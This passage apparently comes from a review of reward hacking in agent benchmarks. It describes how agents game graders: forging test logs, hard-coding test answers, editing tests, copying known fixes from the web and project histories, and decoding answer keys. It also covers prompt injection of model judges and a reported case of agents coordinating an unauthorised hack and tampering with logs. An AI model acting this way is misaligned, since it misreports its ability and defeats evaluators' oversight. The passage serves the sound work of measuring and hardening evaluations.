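| Judge prompt injection | A model judge follows instructions hidden in the agent's answer | Mark off the agent's text, strip out anything that looks like an instruction, and check verdicts against fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong or catch-all answers | Require close matches for short answers, and test the grader on wrong ones |
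| Gaps in evaluation logic | Some path through the grader gives credit without checking the work | Run an agent that submits nothing, and investigate any points it gets |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a log or result file that the agent could have written | Work out the result independently |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights | Grant only what each task requires |

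The flaws often combine. AgentBench, which tests agents on several kinds of task, ran some of the agent's answers as code. The program that ran them could also control other containers on the same computer, which it didn't need to do. A grading mistake could therefore have let an agent take over the whole testing machine.

Wang and colleagues turned the design rules into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for builders to answer before they release a benchmark. The questions cover isolation (six), handling of the agent's output (four), model judges (five), answer matching and other scoring details (five), evaluation logic (three), and permissions (five). The remaining two require the builder to attack the benchmark, first by reading the grader's code and assuming that the agent controls each input, and then by testing the whole process from set-up to score. The Agentic Benchmark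 Checklist partly overlaps with this one but focuses more on the quality of tasks and reporting.

One of the 30 questions would have exposed the τ-bench fault, because under it, any task that awards points for an empty response is flawed. The experiments tested BenchJack and its patches but not the checklist, so there is no direct evidence yet that following the checklist makes benchmarks harder to game.

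### What the audit found

BenchJack's exploits passed all or nearly all of the tasks on nine of the ten benchmarks. The lowest of these results was 79 of 88 on SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, where a technical problem with the containers caused the nine failures. On the tenth benchmark, AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks, which were all of the tasks in the main database set and none of the others.

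The flaw scan listed 219 flaws. Four kinds were especially common: answers within the agent's reach, graders that run the agent's text as code, gaps in evaluation logic, and trust in output that the agent could have written. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were less common, but one of them usually exposed every task, so a builder could repair dozens of small flaws without making the benchmark much safer. Some other flaws were about as broad. NetArena, a benchmark of network administration, ran the agent's code inside the grader's process, which exposed 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks.

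The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the exploit results, because BenchJack confirmed only the flaws its exploits used. A language model flagged the rest from reading the code, and some could be wrong or impossible to exploit.

### Exploitable is not the same as exploited

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for models to devise. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) therefore goes too far in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* by taking the April audit to mean that benchmark scores measure nothing.

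Published scores are some evidence that models aren't cheating on every task. An exploit that worked on every task would give a model a score of nearly 100%. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks was initially 23.3%, so the model that earned it can't have used such an exploit throughout. It could still have cheated on individual tasks, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did when it copied some of its SWE-bench fixes from the projects' histories. Scores also become weaker evidence as honest scores approach 100%.

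We also can't infer the size of the error in a score from the share of tasks that are exploitable. BenchJack passed all 812 WebArena tasks, but the grading faults that Zhu and colleagues measured there had raised real agents' scores by at most 5.2%. OSWorld was just as exploitable, but the fault they measured there made scores too low.

Exploitability also depends on what the attacker knows. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) tested three frontier models on tasks from five command-line benchmarks, with instructions to pass without doing the work. Unlike BenchJack, the models couldn't read the graders. They cheated successfully on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026),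 reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers assigned attacks to tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

Both counts are far below BenchJack's result on Terminal-Bench, but newer models need less help. Zeng and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to cheat on a different selection of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, again without showing it the graders, and it succeeded at least once on 87% of them. A benchmark that resisted early-2026 models may therefore be vulnerable to models released a few months later.

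### Patching and attacking again

BenchJack can also work in a loop with a second coding agent that repairs the benchmark. After each round of patches, BenchJack audits the new version and tries to build another exploit. The loop ends when BenchJack can't build one, or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. On most benchmarks, however, BenchJack soon found a new one.

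| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed by a new exploit after one round of patches | Main weakness that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | Agent and grader share a container |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 | Public data still reveals the answers |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 | Agent has administrator rights in the grader's container |
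| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 | Agent has administrator rights in the grader's container |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | Grader trusts output that the agent's patch can forge |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 | Agent's code runs in the grader's process |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 | Grader reads test logs that the agent's patch can forge |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 | Some checks run in the agent's container |
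| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 | Agents get credit for calling a task impossible without giving a reason |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 | Loose matching of short answers |

Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds on the last four benchmarks in the table, which had the better designs. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

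The best predictor of whether a patch would hold was whether the agent controlled the source of the grader's evidence. An agent that shares a container with the grader can alter the files, programs and settings the grader depends on, and each patch protects only some of them. In Terminal-Bench, for instance, a patch enclosed the test results in a secret code to prove they were genuine. But the agent still had full control of the container in which the tests ran, so forged results could end up inside the same code.

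Programming benchmarks are harder to secure because their tests have to run the agent's code. The patched SWE-bench Verified rejected any submission that touched certain configuration files, but ordinary project code also runs during the tests and can interfere with them. The patches to SWE-Bench Pro went further by blocking network access, preventing the agent's code from writing to the grader's files, and moving the program that interprets the results outside the container. The new exploit worked on Python projects but failed on all 465 tasks in other languages.

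A hackable share of zero means only that the attacks tried so far have failed. BenchJack's first exploit for AgentBench failed on all the operating-system tasks, but its second passed 135 of them through a weakness the patches had left in place. The exploitable share of OSWorld rose from 73% in April to 100% in May. The attacker and the repairer in the loop also ran on the same coding agent, so they may have missed the same weaknesses.

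### Repairs that reject honest work

A patch that blocks exploits can also reject honest solutions. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remained exploitable after their patches, but not how many honest solutions still passed. One of the OSWorld patches scores zero on any task where the expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine, which stops cheating from earning points but also makes those tasks impossible to pass. Another accepts an agent's verdict that a task is impossible only after the agent has taken three other actions, so an agent that recognised the problem immediately would fail.

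In the loop that Zhong and colleagues designed, a "hacker" model attacks the grader, a "fixer" patches it, and a "solver" then tries the task honestly. The loop keeps a patch only if the solver still passes. For KernelBench, the team saved computing time by checking patches against a stored solution instead. The success rate of attacks by stronger models fell to 0%, but so did the pass rate of honest solutions, because the patches blocked a standard way of loading code that the stored solution didn't use. After the team had a model relax two of the defences, more than 90% of honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

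On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the team used a real solver, and the results were more modest. After the repairs, a stronger model's attacks succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. For one task, which involved repairing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected some that had solved the problem in a different, legitimate way.

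Some tasks can't be fixed. One required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. A grader inside a container can't read the disk directly, so it can't distinguish a file the agent overwrote from one it only deleted.

### How much separation helps

Zeng and colleagues tested separation and repeated patching, separately and together. They first moved each grader into its own container and copied the agent's output into it. They based the list of files to copy on what a reference solution changed, but deliberately kept it broad at first, so it usually included the agent's whole working folder. They then ran the patching loop for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both attacker and repairer. Each patch had to pass a review, leave the grader still accepting a set of known good solutions, and keep the task solvable by a fresh agent.

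Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked the results under three conditions: with no help, with descriptions of publicly known exploits, and with access to the grader's code. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Version of the benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
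|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Patched only | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Separated and patched | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Running the grader in a separate container accounted for most of the protection against known exploits, and patching without this separation barely helped against them. But separation made almost no difference against an attacker that could read the grader, because the files copied into the new container can themselves be misleading. In one programming task, the agent's whole project folder was copied, including test files that the agent could have rewritten. The loop changed the setup to copy only the file the agent had to fix and gave the grader its own tests.

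After all the repairs, an attacker with the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts. Many benchmarks publish their graders, so a model could learn the code in training or look it up during a run.

The experiment also shows that builders can sometimes add separation later, at least when a task's result is a file. It is harder when the result is a running program or the state of a whole machine. Builders who plan for separation can define from the start what the agent must hand over, instead of working it out for hundreds of existing tasks.

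### Changes by benchmark maintainers

Several maintainers have made this kind of change. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent benchmarks that FrontierSWE and SkillsBench use, added an option in May 2026 to grade in a separate container. Builders have to switch it on. The grader can then read only the files the task copies across, so it can't check, for example, whether a server the agent was supposed to start is still running.

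The maintainers of Terminal-Bench added separate containers in version 3.0. As part of their review, they also run a deliberately cheating agent against new tasks. According to Zeng and colleagues, the project has adopted an early version of the hacker-fixer loop. Agents still have open internet access, because the maintainers want to test them with their full set of tools. The maintainers instruct agents not to search for solutions and call this surprisingly effective, though they give no figures. They dropped two tasks in version 4.0 because the solutions had become public.

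Terminal-Bench also numbers its versions by how much must be redone after a change. A new task or a longer time limit requires running the agents again, while a repair to a grader, such as closing a route to reward hacking, only requires regrading work the project has already stored. Repairs therefore use far fewer resources, and the maintainers can correct old scores along with new ones.

SWE-Bench Pro's original harness graded each patch in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass by tampering with a program the grader needed, without editing any source code. Version 2 applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, which removes any tampered programs. The patch itself can still contain a forgery, so the team also audits traces.

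Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, submitters must supply a trace for every passing run. A model judge checks each trace, and runs with reward hacking score zero. If the developer cheated, the maintainers remove the whole submission. In one case, a company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Zhong and colleagues point out that repairing the grader cannot prevent this, because a developer who controls the harness can give the agent the answers.

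## What agents' records show

To find out whether agents actually exploit a benchmark's flaws, auditors have to examine the traces of ordinary runs. There are usually too many traces for people to read, so most auditors search them with a language model and then check some of its findings by hand.

### From rare cases to routine copying

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US agency NIST, published one of the first such reviews in late 2025. It searched the logs of evaluations it had already run and found few successful cases of cheating, each of which people confirmed. Cybench, which met every item on tasks and grading in Zhu and colleagues' review, requires an agent to find a secret string in a vulnerable system. GPT-5 found the solution online three times, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a newer version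 of the code. Another model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the bug. In one of them, it disabled a check that was failing when it shouldn't.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none ever guessed right.

Later models copied far more. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how Laguna M.1, a model from the coding-model company Poolside, jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its results on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. The traces showed that the agent was copying fixes from later versions of the projects, which the benchmark's builders had left in the containers.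 After Poolside removed them, the agent looked for the same fixes on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives, another code-hosting site and the registries that distribute released software. Some of these searches failed, but the team concluded that it couldn't block every route because many tasks require internet access.

Other developers have had similar experiences. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes models that copied fixes from project histories, leftover build files and duplicate source folders, in training and in tests on SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues found that agents sometimes made fake versions of software they couldn't download. These runs passed when the grader used the agent's own container but failed in a clean one.

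Sealing the environment stops agents from copying the fix, but they may still try. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 new tasks from Linux and two other large projects, in containers with no network access and no later project history. Nearly every model still looked for the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. None did so when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice. In one trace, an agent stuck on a Linux bug reasoned that benchmarks often start from a copy of the whole project, so the fix might still be somewhere in the files. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers. That fits what the developers saw during training, but Gui couldn't test it without access to the nine models' training.

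An agent can also use its knowledge of the benchmark itself. BrowseComp consists of difficult questions that agents have to research on the web. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In a revised system card for the model, Anthropic reports that an improved search of its multi-agent runs found 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, the agents still answered 8 correctly, and the score dropped slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

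### Tracing a shortcut to the score

A suspicious action in a trace doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Shao and colleagues' auditing method, HackDetect, requires evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the resulting score overstates the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

In one task from the benchmark AutoLab, for example, an agent had to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best possible network is public, and the task description identified it. The agent submitted the published network, its trace contained no search of its own, and the grader gave it full marks. This case includes all three steps. The second step is missing if an agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer, and the third is missing if it copies leaked labels but scores zero. The one exception to this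 order is a faulty grader that gives marks to an empty submission, which makes the score misleading even though the agent used no shortcut.

HackDetect first filters each trace for events that might matter. A judge model, GPT-5.5 in this study, then examines one event at a time together with the benchmark's rules. The judge can open the stored files but can't run anything or change the score. Finally, a program checks that the evidence the judge cites exists in the records.

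The size of the distortion is the gap *G*:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it

Calculating *G* requires a second score for the same task, such as one from a rerun after the builders fix the flaw. Most audits don't have one, so they can show that a score is misleading but not by how much.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The share of traces with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67%. It was highest for Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific problems, where agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its answer. That sample included only runs that passed, and 331 of the 494 had a confirmed problem, which is about a third of all 960 runs. AutoLab's share was nearly as high, at 24 of 36 traces, and every other sample was below 22%. Across all the samples except Frontier Science, including AutoLab, 100 of 1,891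 traces had a confirmed problem, or about 5%.

Even that 5% isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. Five of the samples (from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench) contained only traces that already looked suspicious, so their rates are probably higher than those of the full benchmarks. Four of the five samples with no problems came from the team's internal benchmarks.

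To test the judge, the team labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs that had copied from the source paper (a recall of 0.76) and wrongly flagged 2 runs that had not (a precision of 0.94). Since it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the 67% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

However, the precision figure doesn't apply to benchmarks where cheating is rare. The labelled set had only 12 honest runs, and the judge wrongly flagged 2 of them, or 17%. At that rate, a benchmark with no cheating would appear to have more cheating than most of those in the study. The judge must be more accurate on some benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 139 traces from MLS-Bench and agreed with all 21 human labels there. But a result like DeepSWE's, where the judge flagged 5 of 111 traces, is only convincing if someone checks each flagged trace.

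The team could calculate *G* in five cases, and the gaps ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest was for an empty submission to WildClawBench that got full marks. Two gaps, of about 0.84 and 0.86, were for flaws that the builders of a benchmark called EdgeBench had found while making it. Another came from a test that Shao and colleagues set up themselves. An agent had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the dataset listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639 with it and 0.018 without it. Randomizing the order would fix the problem.

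The gap for Frontier Science is the smallest. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. This gap is also the hardest to interpret, because agents that never found the paper may also have worked less thoroughly in other ways. All five gaps describe particular flaws or groups of runs, not how much a benchmark's overall score is inflated.

### Repeating the test without the shortcut

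That requires running the whole benchmark twice. Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own coding model, Composer, did this with SWE-Bench Pro. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, first had a model audit 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling the auditor which runs had passed. The audit found that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

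Cursor then removed the history before each run, restored it only for grading, and blocked internet access except to an approved list of software registries. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Copied fixes had contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points (63%), but the score fell by only 14 points. So in roughly three out of four cases where the model copied a fix, it could probably have solved the task anyway. This estimate is rough because results vary from run to run and the restrictions also blocked legitimate research.

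Cursor competes with Anthropic, and the article also recommends Cursor's own private benchmark. But Cursor's own product, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Zheng, Shang and colleagues built another repaired version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Dan and colleagues report that on this version, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Luck alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so around 170 of the passes probably depended on the leaks, which would be 23 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. While preparing their own version, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds, which is close to the estimate from Cursor's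 figures.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) removed later versions of the code from the containers, then ran three openly available models with and without internet access. Three judge models voted on whether each run had tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut had worked. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried a shortcut in about 90% of runs both with and without internet access, but the share of runs in which a shortcut worked fell from 79% with access to 34% without it.

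| Model | Benchmark | Score with open access (%) | Score with restricted access (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | Jain |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 | Jain |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0 | 75.2 | Jain |
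| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 | Jain |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | SWE-bench Multilingual | 89.6 | 76.9 | Ludwig and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.7 | 75.1 | Ludwig and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSWE | 62.2 | 57.8 | Ludwig and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSWE | 65.5 | 64.0 | Ludwig and colleagues |

The inflation differs so much between models that it distorts comparisons. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points with open access but only 6 with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from the leaks. Composer 2.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.4 with open access but almost 4 points below it with restricted access.

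DeepSWE's tasks are new, so there are no published fixes to copy, and cutting off internet access lowered the models' scores by only 1.5 to 4.4 points. Losing documentation and other legitimate help therefore probably explains only a small part of the 13-point falls on SWE-bench Multilingual. The models still tried to find shortcuts in more than half of their DeepSWE runs, but no more than 8% of runs passed with the help of one, so a high rate of attempts doesn't necessarily mean an inflated score.

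### How to count runs that cheated

An evaluator that finds cheating but can't repeat the test has to decide how to count the affected runs. That choice can strongly affect the result, as it did when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

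The table shows METR's estimates under three counting rules. The last column applies the same rules to the passing runs in which Cursor's auditor found a copied fix.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 87% |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | 71% |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | 32% |
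| Repeat the test with restricted access | Not reported | 73% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3-hour estimate, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Counting cheating runs as successes treats a shortcut as equivalent to doing the work. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, as Gui found. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

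For Claude, excluding the passing runs that involved copying gives the score closest to the repeated test's result. That may be a coincidence, and some of the failed runs probably involved copying too. Counting the copied passes as failures gives a score 41 points below the repeated result, while counting them as passes gives one 14 points above it. Counting them as failures is stricter, but it isn't always more cautious, because an underestimate is the worse mistake when an evaluation is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous.

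### When looking something up is legitimate

Looking things up is a normal part of programming and research, so an auditor needs a standard for which lookups count as cheating. CAISI bases its definition on what the evaluator intended to measure, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Unintended solutions can also put models that stick to the intended task at an unfair disadvantage in comparisons.

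For benchmarks built from old bugs, CAISI's standard leads to a fairly clear test of whether the information an agent used would have been available to someone doing the work in reality. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the project's past changes, its documentation and the source code of other software it uses. The programmer can't copy the fix, because it doesn't exist yet, so an agent shouldn't copy it either, whether from GitHub or from a later release in a software registry.

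Whether finding an existing solution counts as a valid result depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Jain points out that some tests are meant to measure how well agents use everything around a real codebase, so open access may be part of the task. If a company wants to know whether an agent can solve its customers' problems by any reasonable means, finding an existing solution is a good result, but it is no evidence that the agent can diagnose an unfamiliar bug.

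Some cases are unclear even when the purpose is known. In a Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, Poolside's agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call this cheating, since recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. They were less forgiving of a GPT-5.4 agent that was supposed to extract a player's moves from a video of the game *Zork I* but searched a speedrunning website for the solution instead. The list of moves might be correct, but the run wouldn't show that the agent could extract it from the video.

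Auditors also disagree about fixes that a model remembers from training. Gui counts such a fix as honest work because the model had the knowledge before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut if the agent uses it in its code, but not if the agent only mentions it in its reasoning. The same run can therefore count as honest in one study and as cheating in the other. Ludwig and colleagues' rule is more useful for judging whether an agent can solve new problems, because a remembered fix won't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

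Gui's definition is strict in other places. Its most serious category includes searching the computer's installed libraries, which programmers routinely do. Gui makes an exception for one task about a build failure, where the search was clearly part of the job, but some of the other cases may be just as innocent.

Differences like these make it risky to call a particular model honest. Apart from that build task, Gui found no cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problems people had reported with earlier ones. Yet the same model copied fixes from the web in more than half of Cursor's runs. In Gui's very different setting, agents could read the code but not edit it, the tasks were new, and each model had only 60 runs. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs when Dan and colleagues left the network open.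 That might be a real improvement, or the tasks and harness might have given it less reason to visit those sites.

Benchmark builders can avoid some of these disputes by stating in each task which sources the agent may use. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts forbidding agents to copy existing solutions. This reduced copying but didn't eliminate it, and it made it fair to penalise agents that still copied.

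### What trace audits miss

Memory is the hardest shortcut to detect, because an agent that remembers a fix doesn't have to search for it, and its trace may contain only a quick, correct solution. Shao and colleagues left three such runs out of their accuracy calculation. Ludwig and colleagues' judges had to rely on the agents' written reasoning. They found that 15% to 26% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual passed with the help of a shortcut even when the agents had no internet access. Memory was probably the main shortcut, since the team had also removed the later code. The restricted scores in the table above may therefore still be too high.

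Other shortcuts look like good engineering. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs in the warm-up and the timed part. One agent wrote a program that stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timed part measured how fast the program could look them up. Storing results is a standard way to make programs faster, so an auditor could recognise the problem only by knowing how the test worked. Using new inputs in the timed part would prevent this.

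Automated judges also tend to find only what their designers told them to look for. Adams and colleagues therefore have people read traces regularly as well, and some of the shortcuts at Poolside were found during open-ended reviews. Even for known shortcuts, judges and people don't always agree. When people checked a sample of the verdicts from Ludwig and colleagues' judge on one model, they agreed with 88% of the verdicts on whether the agent had tried a shortcut and 82% of the verdicts on whether the shortcut had worked.

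All of this assumes that the records are complete and that each agent worked alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated, and that agents working to trick the scorer also tried to tamper with logs.

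Models could also become better at hiding what they do. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and found the model's misbehaviour fairly obvious. It took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

Finally, a stored trace records what an agent did under one set of instructions. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, and METR believes that the wording of its own prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. If two models cheat at different rates in separate audits, different prompts may explain the gap. Researchers have to change one condition at a time to find out what causes the cheating.

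## Experiments designed to reveal cheating

An ordinary trace often doesn't show why an agent did something. Opening a file to understand the project can look the same as opening it to find the answer. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by designing experiments in which cheating leaves evidence that honest work rarely leaves. They can set tasks that no honest agent can pass, withhold some of the tests, or leave an answer within reach and log whether the agent opens it. They can also vary the instructions and measure the effect.

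### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes its tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In the "one-off" version of each task, a single expected value is wrong. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, the team ran both the maintainers' fix and an empty patch, and discarded any altered task that either one passed.

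An honest agent should score zero, so the pass rate measures how often an agent cheats. The agent can read and edit the tests, and it gets up to ten submissions with feedback on the failures. In the main experiments, it was instructed to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description.

The team tested eight models, all now old. GPT-5, the most capable, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the result needed to pass it. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the few remaining passes came from solutions written to allow for unexpected tests, so a pass on an impossible task isn't always cheating.

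The wording of the prompt greatly affected cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest of four prompts and 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible because the two conflicted, so some of the cheating was arguably obedience. But the rate stayed above 85% with a prompt that didn't tell the model to pass the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

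### Held-out tests beside visible ones

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems that can be solved honestly. The agents also received a test script and most of the test cases, but the researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten. An agent that hard-codes the visible answers instead of solving the problem should pass the visible cases and fail the hidden ones. The researchers also used model judges and an alarm for edited test files to detect cheating, and people reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

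Explicit cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests, at 0.7% for Codex with GPT-5, 2.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and 0.7% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a valid answer, but the grader accepted only (20250126, 1) for the first example. On these nine, Codex cheated four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice, so faulty tests can encourage cheating.

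The held-out cases were a poor way to detect cheating. Across the three agents, nine solutions to the sound problems passed the visible cases but failed a held-out one. Four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were rough methods that work only for some inputs, and two were explicit cheating. The comparison also missed three other explicit cheats, two because they failed the visible cases as well and one because it passed everything. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge did much better.

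They counted rough methods, such as code that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for large ones, separately as misaligned behaviour that falls short of reward hacking. Claude Code used such methods on 20.7% of the sound problems, so counting them as reward hacking would raise its rate from 2.1% to about 23%.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied the held-out design to much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

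Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The team ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several different models. Nearly all of them scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests. The gap also grew with the size of the program, rising at the 90th percentile by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The cheating was blatant in some runs, including one where an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored test inputs.

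Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking because, they argue, the held-out tests require nothing that the written specification doesn't. But an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. Suppose each feature passes all its visible tests and works in 90% of other situations. If a held-out test combines three such features and their failures are independent, the program will pass it 73% of the time (0.9³), which leaves a gap of 27 points without any gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. Δ is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of how often agents cheat.

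### Planted shortcuts

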